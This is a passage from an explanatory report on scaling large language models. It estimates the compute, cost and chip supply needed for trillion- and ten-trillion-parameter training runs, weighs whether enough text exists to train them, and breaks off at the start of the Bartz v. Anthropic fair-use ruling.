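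The two teams disagreed partly because they counted parameters differently. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, the table that turns tokens into numbers, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them. In a small model, that table makes up most of the parameters. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) lists a series of models in which the largest is 174 times the size of the smallest, or about 2,500 times when counted Kaplan's way. Kaplan's method therefore makes the best model size appear to grow much faster with compute than it really does. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) describes the difference in counting as one of the main causes of the different exponents.

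Hoffmann and colleagues also attribute Kaplan and colleagues' conclusion that size should grow faster than text partly to the training schedule. A training program usually makes smaller adjustments towards the end of a run, which improves the final model. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run and took some of their measurements partway through, before the adjustments had become small. That made training on less text look worse than it was.

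The ratio of 20 is a rough guide. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputes the confidence intervals that Hoffmann and colleagues reported. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the ratio gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget, so companies that also count running costs go far above it, as described earlier.

It isn't obvious which parameters to count for a mixture-of-experts model. Kimi K2 was trained on about 475 tokens per active parameter but only 15 per total parameter. Trinity Large, from the American company Arcee AI, was trained on about 1,300 tokens per active parameter and 43 per total parameter, based on figures in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026).

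### What two trillion-parameter runs cost

A dense model with one trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, needs 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Kimi K2's training run, with 32.6 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fortieth as much. Most of the difference, a factor of 31, comes from having fewer active parameters, and the rest from the shorter training text.

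To convert these numbers into a cost, assume that the company uses Nvidia H100 chips, which can each do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that training achieves 40% of that speed. Each chip then does 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. Also assume a price of $3 per chip-hour, the rate Erdil used for the similar H200.

| Run | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | H100-hours | Cost |
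|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.4 million | $1.2 million |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.9 million | $2.8 million |
| Kimi K2 | 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 million | $6.3 million |
| Dense trillion-parameter model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 83 million | $250 million |

Large customers probably pay less than $3 per H100-hour. According to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Its capacity grew during that year from the equivalent of about 0.4 million H100s to 1.7 million, so it paid roughly $2 per H100-hour. At that rate the dense run would cost about $170 million. GPU-hour prices rose about 30% during 2026, according to the same article.

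A company that owns its chips pays even less. Epoch AI lists the H100 at $25,000, or about 70 cents an hour over four years, excluding servers, buildings and electricity.

None of these figures includes salaries, post-training or the experiments before the final run. The experiments can cost more than the run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments.

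Mistral trained Large 4 for about two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. That is 5.8 million chip-hours, which would cost $17 million to $29 million at $3 to $5 per chip-hour. Each chip can do roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at 40% of that speed the cluster would have done about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, seven times as many as K2's training needed.

The figure of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is probably too high, because it would have been enough to train Large 4, which has 49 billion active parameters, on about 70 trillion tokens. If Mistral used 20 trillion, its chips averaged 11% of their peak speed or spent part of the two months on something else. At 40% of peak, Mistral's cluster could repeat K2's run in nine days, but would need nearly a year for the dense trillion-parameter run.

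The richest companies could also afford the dense run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4 and xAI used 4.6 × 10²⁶ to train Grok-3, released in February 2025. Training a dense trillion-parameter model would take about a quarter of Grok-3's compute. Yet every trillion-parameter model whose active parameter count is public uses a mixture of experts.

### How a mixture-of-experts model chooses its experts

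K2 sends each token to eight of its 384 experts in almost every layer, and the model has to learn in training how to choose them. Sirovatka and colleagues describe how this works in Trinity Large. At each layer, a list of numbers represents the token, and each expert has a list of the same length. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. The experts with the highest scores process the token. The model then adds up their outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and adds the output of the shared expert. Training adjusts the experts' lists along with all the other parameters.

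Left alone, this process tends to favour a few experts. An expert that receives more tokens early on learns more, so it scores higher and receives even more tokens. The others learn little and waste the memory they occupy. Trinity's training program therefore keeps a correction for each expert. If an expert receives fewer tokens than average, the program raises its correction, which makes the model more likely to choose it. The correction affects only which experts the model chooses, not the weight of their outputs.

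In the usual version of this method, the correction moves up or down by a fixed amount at each step, so it can keep overshooting the right value. Sirovatka and colleagues suspected this was one reason the choice of experts became unstable in their first attempts to train Trinity Large. They made the steps shrink as an expert's share approached the average, and smoothed them over time. The final run finished without sudden jumps in loss, but the team also used other stabilising measures, so it isn't clear how much the new steps helped.

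A 2022 study by Clark and colleagues found that adding experts to models of this kind helps less as the models get larger. Hoffmann and colleagues, writing the same year, note that Clark's team trained every model on the same number of tokens, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

The Kimi Team's later trials were more encouraging, because designs that left more experts idle needed less compute to reach the same loss. But K2's final run used over 3,000 times as much compute as the largest of those trials, so the team was extrapolating a long way. Other companies have since made similar choices, and the trillion-parameter models with published active sizes use 3% to 5% of their parameters per token.

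Training K2 cost a fortieth of what it would cost to train a dense model that used all trillion parameters for every token and trained on more text. The dense model should predict better than K2, but companies choose the mixture of experts because they think the improvement isn't worth forty times the money.

### Costs that remain with a mixture of experts

Idle experts still take up memory, so K2's 1.04 trillion parameters occupy about 2.1 terabytes at two bytes each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a company needs 26 of them just to hold the model. Training takes more memory because the program also stores the corrections to each parameter and a running record of past corrections. A common training method uses about 16 bytes per parameter, so K2 would need around 17 terabytes, or more than 200 H100s, before the program had processed any text. A dense trillion-parameter model would need about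 the same amount of memory.

Because the experts are on different chips, data also has to move between chips. K2 sends each token to eight experts in each of 60 layers, or 480 in total. If every expert were on another chip, each token would require 960 transfers, because each result has to come back. Engineers can reduce the number of transfers by grouping experts on the same chip or by using fewer, larger experts. To process tokens faster, Sirovatka and colleagues used larger experts in Trinity Large than in their smaller models.

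The cost of serving a mixture-of-experts model depends heavily on how many people use it at once. For a single user, the chips read only the eight chosen experts and the shared one at each layer. If the chips process 100 tokens from different users together, the model sends those tokens to different experts. Assuming every expert is equally likely to be chosen, about 88% of the experts in a layer will be in use, each processing only about two tokens. The chips must then read most of a trillion parameters from memory but do very little arithmetic with each. A dense model with 33 billion parameters would do a similar amount of arithmetic but read less than a twentieth as much.

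When a provider processes thousands of tokens at a time, the cost per token drops again. The idle experts therefore add little to the price of an answer only if the provider has enough customers to supply that many tokens. A hospital or ministry that runs K2 for its own staff saves on arithmetic but has to pay for nearly all of the memory.

For this reason, raw computing speed is a poor measure of how well chips can serve models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an index, published in November 2026, that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that, by this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The gap suggests that recent chips have improved more in memory and communication than in arithmetic, which would especially help mixture-of-experts models.

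Serving a model can easily take more compute over its lifetime than training it. Producing a token requires only the forward calculation, which takes two operations per active parameter, while training takes six per token. Serving therefore matches training compute once customers have used three times as many tokens as the training text contained, or about 47 trillion tokens for K2. Epoch AI estimates in its AI Chip Users explorer that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between serving customers and research and development in 2025.

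### A dense model with 10 trillion parameters

At 20 tokens per parameter, a dense model with 10 trillion parameters would need 200 trillion training tokens. Whether that much usable text exists is a separate question. Training the model would take 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times as much as for one trillion parameters, because both the model and the text would be ten times as large.

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which was released in July 2025. That is the largest training run Epoch AI knows of, and the new run would need 24 times as much compute. Since 2020, the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, with a 90% interval from fourfold to sixfold. At fivefold a year, a 24-fold increase takes just under two years. Sixfold growth would put the run in spring 2027, and fourfold growth would put it in autumn 2027.

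Using the ratio of 20 for such a large model is risky, because Hoffmann and colleagues based it on models with at most about 16 billion parameters. The estimates from their three methods also diverge as the compute budget grows. For the same 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the method with the exponent of 0.46 gives an optimum of about 4 trillion parameters and roughly 500 trillion training tokens. So a company with enough compute for a dense 10 trillion-parameter model might still be better off training a smaller one.

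Under the same assumptions, the run would take 8.3 billion H100-hours and cost $25 billion. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that computing performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023. Two more years at that rate would cut the cost to about $11 billion.

One data centre already has enough chips for the run. Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), is the largest known AI data centre. It has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s and could finish the run in about seven and a half months if it did nothing else. Meta's Hyperion site, which Epoch AI expects to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, would need about three months.

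### Whether compute can keep growing fivefold a year

The fivefold growth rate is based mostly on older models, because Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025. In July 2026, Grok 4 was still the largest training run on its list, although the trend implied that another company should have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. Growth may have slowed, or companies may have trained larger models without disclosing the compute they used, and the published figures fit both explanations.

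There is better evidence on how much compute the companies have. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of its data centres, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew faster than its power, 17-fold over those two years or about fourfold a year, because newer chips do more with the same power.

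The growth appears to have continued in 2026. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute, roughly triple its 2025 budget. With chips improving by 49% a year, that would buy about 4.5 times as much compute, though this year's higher rental prices would reduce that figure. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and its spending has been growing fourfold a year. A single run costing $11 billion to $25 billion would still be a large expense for companies with these budgets, but it is no longer implausible.

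Part of the past growth came from longer training runs, and runs will soon stop getting longer. Epoch AI found that the length of leading training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and the trend reaches that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, computing power would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, and the 24-fold increase would take two and a half years instead of two. That would move the 10-trillion-parameter run to early 2028.

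The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the leading companies' use of them. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The total computing power installed worldwide roughly tripled in 2025. At these rates, a company can increase its compute fourfold a year only by taking a larger share of the total.

The largest AI companies still have room to grow faster than the world's total computing power for AI. Epoch AI's central estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI at the end of 2025 add up to the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s, about 38% of the 16 million it thinks were operating worldwide. If the five companies kept growing fourfold a year while the total tripled, they would be using all of the world's supply in a little over three years. They would have trouble getting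 enough chips before then, because recommendation systems, image generators and smaller AI companies also need them.

OpenAI and Anthropic also own very few of the chips they use. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google and Meta train competing models and may prefer to keep more of their chips for themselves.

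Once the leading companies can't increase their share of the world's compute, their growth will depend on how quickly the whole world adds it. Epoch AI's article on the frontier labs calculates that quadrupling their compute each year would then require capital spending on AI to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI begins to speed up economic growth dramatically. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that the largest cloud companies were expected to make nearly $700 billion in capital investments that year, still less than they needed to meet demand.

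Forecasters have underestimated this spending before. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* set out a conservative scenario in which investment in the largest training cluster would level off at $30 billion by 2030. By July 2026, Epoch AI put the capital cost of the site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion. A single site had reached the conservative figure for 2030 in about a year, although the two numbers are not quite comparable because the first covers only computing hardware. The central scenario, with growth of 4.6-fold a year, leads to a $200 billion cluster by 2030. Epoch AI had already lowered its investment assumptions for that scenario because the original ones implied an unreasonable demand for electricity.

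Neither power nor finance looks likely to prevent the 10-trillion-parameter training run. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so companies have already started on most of the sites they could use in 2027 or 2028. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) argues from Anthropic's expansion that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

The trend would be much harder to sustain for another two years after that. A further 25-fold increase would require the equivalent of about 37 million H100s running for seven and a half months, more than twice the number operating worldwide at the end of 2025. The fivefold rate is therefore a reasonable guide to 2027 and perhaps early 2028, but a poor one to 2030.

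A company that wants only 10 trillion parameters can avoid waiting for any of this by using a mixture of experts. Kimi K3 uses 3.7% of its parameters for each token. With the same proportion, a 10 trillion-parameter model would have about 370 billion active parameters, and training it on 50 trillion tokens would take 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is slightly less than for the dense trillion-parameter run and under a quarter of what xAI is thought to have used for Grok 4. Serving the model would be harder, since a single copy at two bytes per parameter would fill the memory of 250 H100s.

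## How much text there is to train on

DeepSeek trained its 1.6-trillion-parameter V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). A dense model with 10 trillion parameters would need about 200 trillion, six times as many. Whether any company could collect that much depends on how much text people have put online, which nobody has counted directly. The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), revised in June 2024.

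### Counting the public web

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Google's index contains 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. They took the average length of a page from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that supplies most open training sets. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. These central values give roughly 440 trillion tokens. The team also ran a simulation that drew each value from its range of uncertainty, and the median was 510 trillion. The median is probably higher because the index could easily be several times larger than 250 billion pages but not several times smaller.

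A check on the page-based estimate starts from the number of internet users. They uploaded an estimated 180 to 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. Scaling that by the number of users in each year and adding up the years gives 3,100 trillion tokens. This total includes posts and messages that search engines can't reach, so it is an upper limit on the amount of text on the public web.

| Stock | Median estimate (tokens) | 95% interval |
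|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 trillion | 100 to 260 trillion |
| Public web in search indexes | 510 trillion | 130 to 2,100 trillion |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 trillion | 1,900 to 5,200 trillion |
| Images, converted to tokens | 300 trillion | none given |
| Video, converted to tokens | 1,350 trillion | none given |

The growth of the web hardly affects the forecast. Villalobos and colleagues found conflicting evidence about how fast the web is growing and settled on a range of 0% to 10% a year. Even at 10% a year, the stock of text would grow by less than half in four years, while training sets growing at their past rate would become 33 times as large.

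Most web text is of little use for training. Villalobos and colleagues cite one team that filtered Common Crawl down to a fifth of its original size, discarded half of what remained, and got its best model from the final tenth. Adding the rest back brought no apparent benefit. Other teams kept more, and Villalobos and colleagues concluded that between 10% and 40% of web text is good enough once duplicates are removed. That leaves 51 to 204 trillion tokens of distinct, usable text out of the median estimate of 510 trillion.

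The revised paper also allows for repetition, since a company can train on the same text more than once, and assumes that this multiplies the usable text by at most five. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the paper, gives the result as about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This figure is the amount of training that the text could support, repeats included, though people often quote it as the amount of human text in existence.

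### When training would use it all up

To put a date on exhaustion, Villalobos and colleagues projected demand in two ways and gave each equal weight. One projection extends the past growth of training sets, 2.4-fold a year, from about 10 trillion tokens in 2024. The other starts from forecasts of training compute and assumes the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Because C = 6ND, and N = D/20 at that ratio, the amount of text is

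D = √(20C/6).

In the median case, demand for training text catches up with supply in 2028, at around 400 trillion tokens and 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The likely range is 2026 to 2032. If companies train on five times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla ratio, to get smaller models that are cheaper to run, this happens about a year earlier.

*Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) takes these dates from earlier work, so it isn't independent support for the forecast. It gives 2028, or possibly 2026 because of "overtraining", which it describes as excessive reuse of data. Villalobos and colleagues use the word differently, to mean a high ratio of tokens to parameters.

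### The forecast against recent training runs

At the projected growth of 2.4-fold a year, the largest training sets would contain 24 trillion tokens in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026. Published runs exceeded this projection in 2025 but fell short of it in 2026. Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3-Max in September 2025. The figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro, seven months later, was 33 trillion, slightly below even the 35 trillion implied by the low end of the growth estimate for 2026.

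| Model | Date | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 14.8 trillion | 400 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 475 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 36 trillion | not stated |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 17 trillion | 1,300 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | April 2026 | 32 trillion | 2,500 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 33 trillion | 670 |
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B | November 2026 | 17.5 trillion | 5,800 |

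The figure for DeepSeek-V3 comes from Kili Technology, which sells training data services. The last row counts only general pre-training. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) lists three further stages, for longer documents and reasoning, which together add just 570 billion tokens.

DeepSeek's training sets grew from 14.8 to 33 trillion tokens in sixteen months, about 1.8-fold a year. At that pace they would reach 100 trillion, the low end of Epoch AI's estimate of the stock of text, in early 2028. They would reach the central estimate of 300 trillion at the end of 2029 and 1,000 trillion two years later. The forecast range of 2026 to 2032 is therefore still reasonable, but 2028 now looks early for the central date. 2026 has nearly passed, and no published training run has come close to 100 trillion tokens.

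Closed models could be exceptions, but their makers rarely publish token counts. The formula above gives about 41 trillion tokens for the compute that Epoch AI attributes to Grok 4. That figure holds only if xAI built a dense model at the Chinchilla ratio and used all of the compute for pre-training, both of which are unlikely.

It is uncertain how much text Kimi K3 was trained on. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Moonshot released the model's weights and code and described how it collected the training data, but did not release the data itself. At K2's ratio of tokens to active parameters, K3 would have needed about 49 trillion tokens. But Moonshot adjusted that ratio for K3, so the true number could be quite different.

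Good text may already be scarce. DeepSeek trained both V4 Pro and V4 Flash on 32 to 33 trillion tokens, although Pro has nearly six times as many parameters. If DeepSeek had chosen the amount of text to suit each model's size, the two amounts would probably differ much more. It more likely used all the text it had, slightly more than 32 trillion tokens, and trained each model on it about once.

### Whether text or compute runs short first

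A company would probably have enough compute to train a dense 10 trillion-parameter model a little before it had enough text. The compute should be within reach in 2027 or early 2028. Training sets would grow from V4 Pro's 33 trillion tokens to 200 trillion by spring 2028 at the rate in Epoch AI's forecast, or by spring 2029 at DeepSeek's rate.

There is probably enough text. Two hundred trillion tokens is two thirds of Epoch AI's central estimate, though twice its low one. The supply is much tighter if no text is repeated in training, because only the most generous assumption about quality leaves that many distinct tokens. The immediate obstacle would be finding and cleaning six times as much text as DeepSeek did.

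Training a dense model on the whole stock would take four times as much compute again. Chip supply makes another two years of fivefold growth unlikely, so the builder would probably run out of compute before running out of public text.

Villalobos and colleagues assumed dense models, and the answer is the opposite for a mixture-of-experts model. If a company used the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of Grok 4 entirely to pre-train a model with K3's 104 billion active parameters, it would need 800 trillion tokens, well over twice the central estimate of the stock. The largest compute budgets are therefore already too big to use only for pre-training a model this sparse on new text. The company could also increase the number of active parameters, do more post-training, or get more out of the text it has.

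Better methods also reduce the amount of training a model needs. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute required for a given level of performance falls by a factor of 2.5 a year. Moonshot measured the same factor between K2 and K3, which came out a year apart. It isn't clear how much of the saving came from needing less text. If much of it did, the stock of text would last longer than forecast.

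### Repeating the text

Repeating text during training is the cheapest and best-studied way to stretch a limited supply of it. Muennighoff and colleagues trained models on limited amounts of text for different numbers of passes and found that repetition could make up for losing up to 75% of the text. Four passes over a quarter of the text did about as well as one pass over all of it.

From these results they fitted a formula for the effective amount of text, D′, meaning the amount of new text that would have produced an equally good model in one pass:

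D′ = U × [1 + R\*(1 − e^(−R/R\*))]

U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass, so four passes mean R = 3. The constant R\* determines how quickly repeats lose their value. The first repeat is worth nearly as much as new text, and each later one is worth less. However many times the text is repeated, its total value can't exceed that of (1 + R\*)U distinct tokens.

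Villalobos and colleagues take from this study a maximum gain of between 3-fold and 15-fold. The range matters a great deal in practice, as the effective amount of text at each end of it shows:

| Passes over the text | Effective text if the maximum is 3× | Effective text if the maximum is 15× |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| 4 | 2.6× | 3.7× |
| 10 | 3.0× | 7.6× |
| 40 | 3.0× | 14.1× |

A company would have to train on its text dozens of times to approach the higher maximum. One to four passes were typical when Villalobos and colleagues wrote, so they limited the gain to fivefold in their forecast. Even a fivefold gain takes nearly six passes in the better case and is impossible in the worse one.

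If the higher maximum applies, seven or eight passes over DeepSeek's corpus of 32 trillion tokens could replace the 200 trillion tokens needed for the dense 10 trillion-parameter model. If the lower maximum applies, repeating the corpus could never match more than 96 trillion tokens of new text. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula also describes how well a model predicts text on average, which is a poor guide to how many facts it can recall.

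Repetition probably helps recall in a more specific way. Training on the same text four times gives a fact that appears on one page four chances to influence the parameters, but always in the same wording. Repetition also doesn't add facts that are missing from the text.

A company with spare compute and a fixed amount of text can also use the compute to train a larger model. DeepSeek V4 Pro took about four times as much compute to train as V4 Flash, on almost the same text. The extra parameters give the model more room to retain that text, but they add no information beyond what the smaller model was trained on.

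### Rewording it

If a model can recall a fact only when a question resembles the sentence it learned from, seeing the fact in several wordings should help. In the *Kimi K2* experiment on encyclopedia text described earlier, one pass over ten rewordings beat ten passes over the original by about five percentage points, with about the same amount of training.

Variety explains the smaller part of that gain. Ten passes over a single rewording, which offers no more variety than ten passes over the original, produced about 70% of it, and the nine additional wordings contributed only 1.6 points. The single rewording may have helped because it stated the facts more directly, or because the partly trained model had already seen the original wording and had little left to learn from it.

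Rewording text takes little compute compared with training. A model has to read each original token and write a new one, and each step takes about two operations per active parameter. Moonshot could have used a model of K2's size to reword a trillion tokens with about 4% of the compute used to train K2, and a smaller model would have needed less.

A faithful rewording contains only the facts of the original. Anything the rewording model adds is either a mistake or a fact it learned elsewhere. Those extra facts can be useful, because a large model trained on a broad corpus can pass on facts that are missing from the text available to train a smaller one. But somebody had already written those facts down, so rewording spreads recorded knowledge between models without increasing the total.

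### Generating new text

Language models already generate text on a scale comparable to the web. OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion words a year. This is about 46 trillion tokens, more than DeepSeek's entire corpus. By comparison, Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year and earn hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

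The best-known objection to training on generated text is model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues trained a model on human writing, then trained each later model on text generated by the one before it. Over the generations the output became more uniform and less realistic, because each model lost some information about the original human writing.

Rare facts are the most likely to be lost when models train on text written by other models. Suppose a fact appears on one page out of a million, and a model writes a million new pages in the same proportions as the original. There is a 37% chance that none of the new pages mentions the fact. If the next model learns only from those pages, it cannot recover the fact. The chance that the fact has disappeared rises to 73% after five generations and 84% after ten. Facts on thousands of pages are almost certain to survive. Real models probably lose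 rare facts faster, because they also tend to favour common statements over unusual ones.

In the same calculation, if developers keep the original million pages and add the generated ones, the fact stays in the training set however many generations follow. Villalobos and colleagues cite several studies, including Shumailov's own, in which mixing human and generated text reduced the damage. They describe the improvement as partial, which seems right, because a rare fact makes up a shrinking share of the mixture as generated text accumulates.

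Collapse is therefore mainly a danger for a company that replaces human text with generated text, or that can't tell them apart. When DeepSeek prepared V4's training data, it filtered out web pages that looked mass-produced by software or written from templates, and gave collapse as the reason. It also increased the share of text in languages other than English to capture rare knowledge from different cultures, which generated English text could not have supplied.

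Generated text is most useful where a program can check it. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry learned to solve geometry problems from synthetic examples alone. In these fields a computer can add to knowledge by producing results that are both new and true, such as a proof that nobody has written down before.

Ordinary prose is much harder to check. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* argues that nobody can reliably verify the quality of synthetic text on open-ended subjects, and that such text lacks the variety of human language. For example, no calculation can establish when a village bridge was built. A model that hasn't learned the date can only guess, and training the next model on that guess would make that model less reliable.

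Moonshot avoided part of this problem in K3's post-training by generating tasks from real documents. According to Neurohive, agents searched the web to extend a map of topics, from broad fields such as chemistry down to narrow technical concepts. Software then retrieved papers, blog posts and code on some of these topics, and the model turned them into exercises, so any new facts came from the documents.

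K3 also learned by trying things out. Its training and evaluation used more than 51 million sandboxes, isolated computer environments where a model can run code and see the results. Villalobos and colleagues think models will probably need to learn from experiments and other contact with the world to go beyond what people already know. Sandboxes let models experiment with software, but not with physical tasks such as surveying a bridge.

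### Adding images, audio and video

Pictures and recordings contain facts that nobody has written down, such as the colour of a shop front or what a retired engineer said in an interview. Repeated or reworded text, by contrast, can only help a model learn what the corpus already contains. Developers can transcribe speech into text, but images need a separate component that converts them into a form the language model can process.

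Villalobos and colleagues estimate that all images and video on the web are equivalent to 1,650 trillion tokens, about three times the raw stock of public text. If every one of those tokens were as useful as text, adding them would multiply the total by 4.2. With demand growing 2.4-fold a year, that would delay exhaustion of the stock by about twenty months. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that including private posts and messages would delay it by a year and a half.

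These equivalents depend heavily on how developers convert a picture into tokens. K3's image component merges each group of four neighbouring pieces of a picture before passing them on. This cuts the number of tokens to a quarter and lets the model handle larger images. A collection of photographs can therefore count as 300 trillion tokens without merging or 75 trillion with it, though it contains the same facts.

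Training on images may also improve a model's handling of text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a study in which several kinds of data helped one another when text made up half of the mixture. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that training on text and images together improved performance on both, and recommends including a modest share of images from early in training instead of adding them near the end. These results are encouraging for models that have to read charts or screens, but neither shows that a model trained on more images recalls more of the facts in its text.

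## Which knowledge companies can collect

Estimates of the stock of text cover the web. Much recorded knowledge is on paper, behind a paywall or inside an organisation's own systems.

### Books and archives

Google tried to count the world's books when it was planning to scan them all. Taycher (2010), in *Books of the world, stand up and be counted!*, put the number at 129,864,880, counting each edition separately. By October 2019 Google had digitised more than 40 million books, about 31% of the 2010 count. Its share of all books in 2019 was smaller, since publishers had released new ones for nine more years.

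*Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) analysed about a million volumes from Harvard's library, which joined Google's scanning project in 2006. The volumes average about 231,000 tokens each. At that length, 130 million books would contain 30 trillion tokens, nearly as many as DeepSeek used to train V4 Pro, and Google's 40 million would contain about 9 trillion.

Computerworld reported a much lower estimate in 2010, when Google's engineering manager Jon Orwant expected the finished collection to have four billion pages and two trillion words. That can't be right for 130 million books, because they would average only 31 pages each. The figures would fit the 12 million books that Google had scanned by then.

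Orwant also estimated that about 20% of the world's books were in the public domain and that 10% to 15% were in print. The remaining two thirds were under copyright but out of print. So only the public-domain books, about 6 trillion tokens of text, are free for anyone to copy.

Much of that free text is old. About 60% of the Harvard volumes are dated between 1820 and 1920, and another third have no usable date. A model that learned medicine from them would learn mostly what doctors believed before penicillin. Cargnelutti and colleagues released the 983,004 volumes they identified as public domain, which contain 242 billion tokens. They initially used a licence that excludes commercial use, so a company would have to negotiate or find the same books elsewhere.

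Archives have digitised less of their holdings than libraries have. Thomas Storrs, a reader of an economics blog, reports that the US National Archives has 13.5 billion pieces of paper and had digitised only 240 million, under 2% (Storrs, 2024). It aimed to reach 500 million by the end of 2026, which would still be less than 4%. Storrs suggests that AI companies could jointly pay to digitise the rest, and considers $1 a record a generous estimate of the cost. That would total about $13 billion, a little more than a dense 10 trillion-parameter training run might cost in two years. Some of the records are classified or restricted, so paying for digitisation wouldn't make all of them available.

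### Journals, records, small languages and unwritten skills

Subscription journals are already digital, so the obstacle is permission. A crawler without a subscription usually gets an article's title and abstract but not its methods or tables. Some authors post free copies, so it is hard to say how much of the literature is out of reach.

Companies, hospitals and governments hold far more data than publishers do. *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*, an essay by Trask and Strahm for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the world has digitised 180 to 200 zettabytes. The largest training set it lists is 180 terabytes. By these figures, the world has digitised about a billion times more data than that training set contains, a thousand times the ratio in the essay's title.

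Bytes are a poor measure of knowledge, though. An hour of high-definition video can take up two gigabytes, about as much as the text of 2,000 Harvard volumes, even if it shows only an empty car park. The records that matter here, such as patient histories, machine readings, unpublished research and accounts, are a small part of the total. They would count as recorded knowledge if the forecast is read literally, but almost none are on the public web.

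For many languages, there is little text to collect in any format. Half of the million most visited websites are mainly in English, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025). Japanese comes second with 6%. Libraries help somewhat. Cargnelutti and colleagues detected 379 languages in the Harvard books, but only 230 had more than a million tokens, roughly four average volumes. The language-detection software also makes mistakes, especially with closely related languages, so some of those with the least text may not be there at all.

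Companies cannot collect unwritten knowledge by crawling the web. An experienced machinist, for example, may hear that a cutting tool is about to break without being able to describe the sound. Such skills fall outside a forecast about recorded knowledge, but they matter for the expert reading of "comprehensive" because specialists use them. A company could record people at work or pay them to explain what they do. Trask and Strahm describe AI companies already paying large numbers of people for such explanations, and consider this method slow and expensive.

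### What US courts have decided

In the United States, the legal dispute over training is mostly about fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the copier took and the effect on the work's market.

The most detailed ruling on books is the *Order on Fair Use* (2025) in Bartz v. Anthropic, a suit by three authors in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books in 2021 and 2022. In 2024 it hired a former head of partnerships from Google's scanning project to obtain "all the books in the world". It then bought millions of print books, many of them used. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

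Judge William Alsup considered each use separately:

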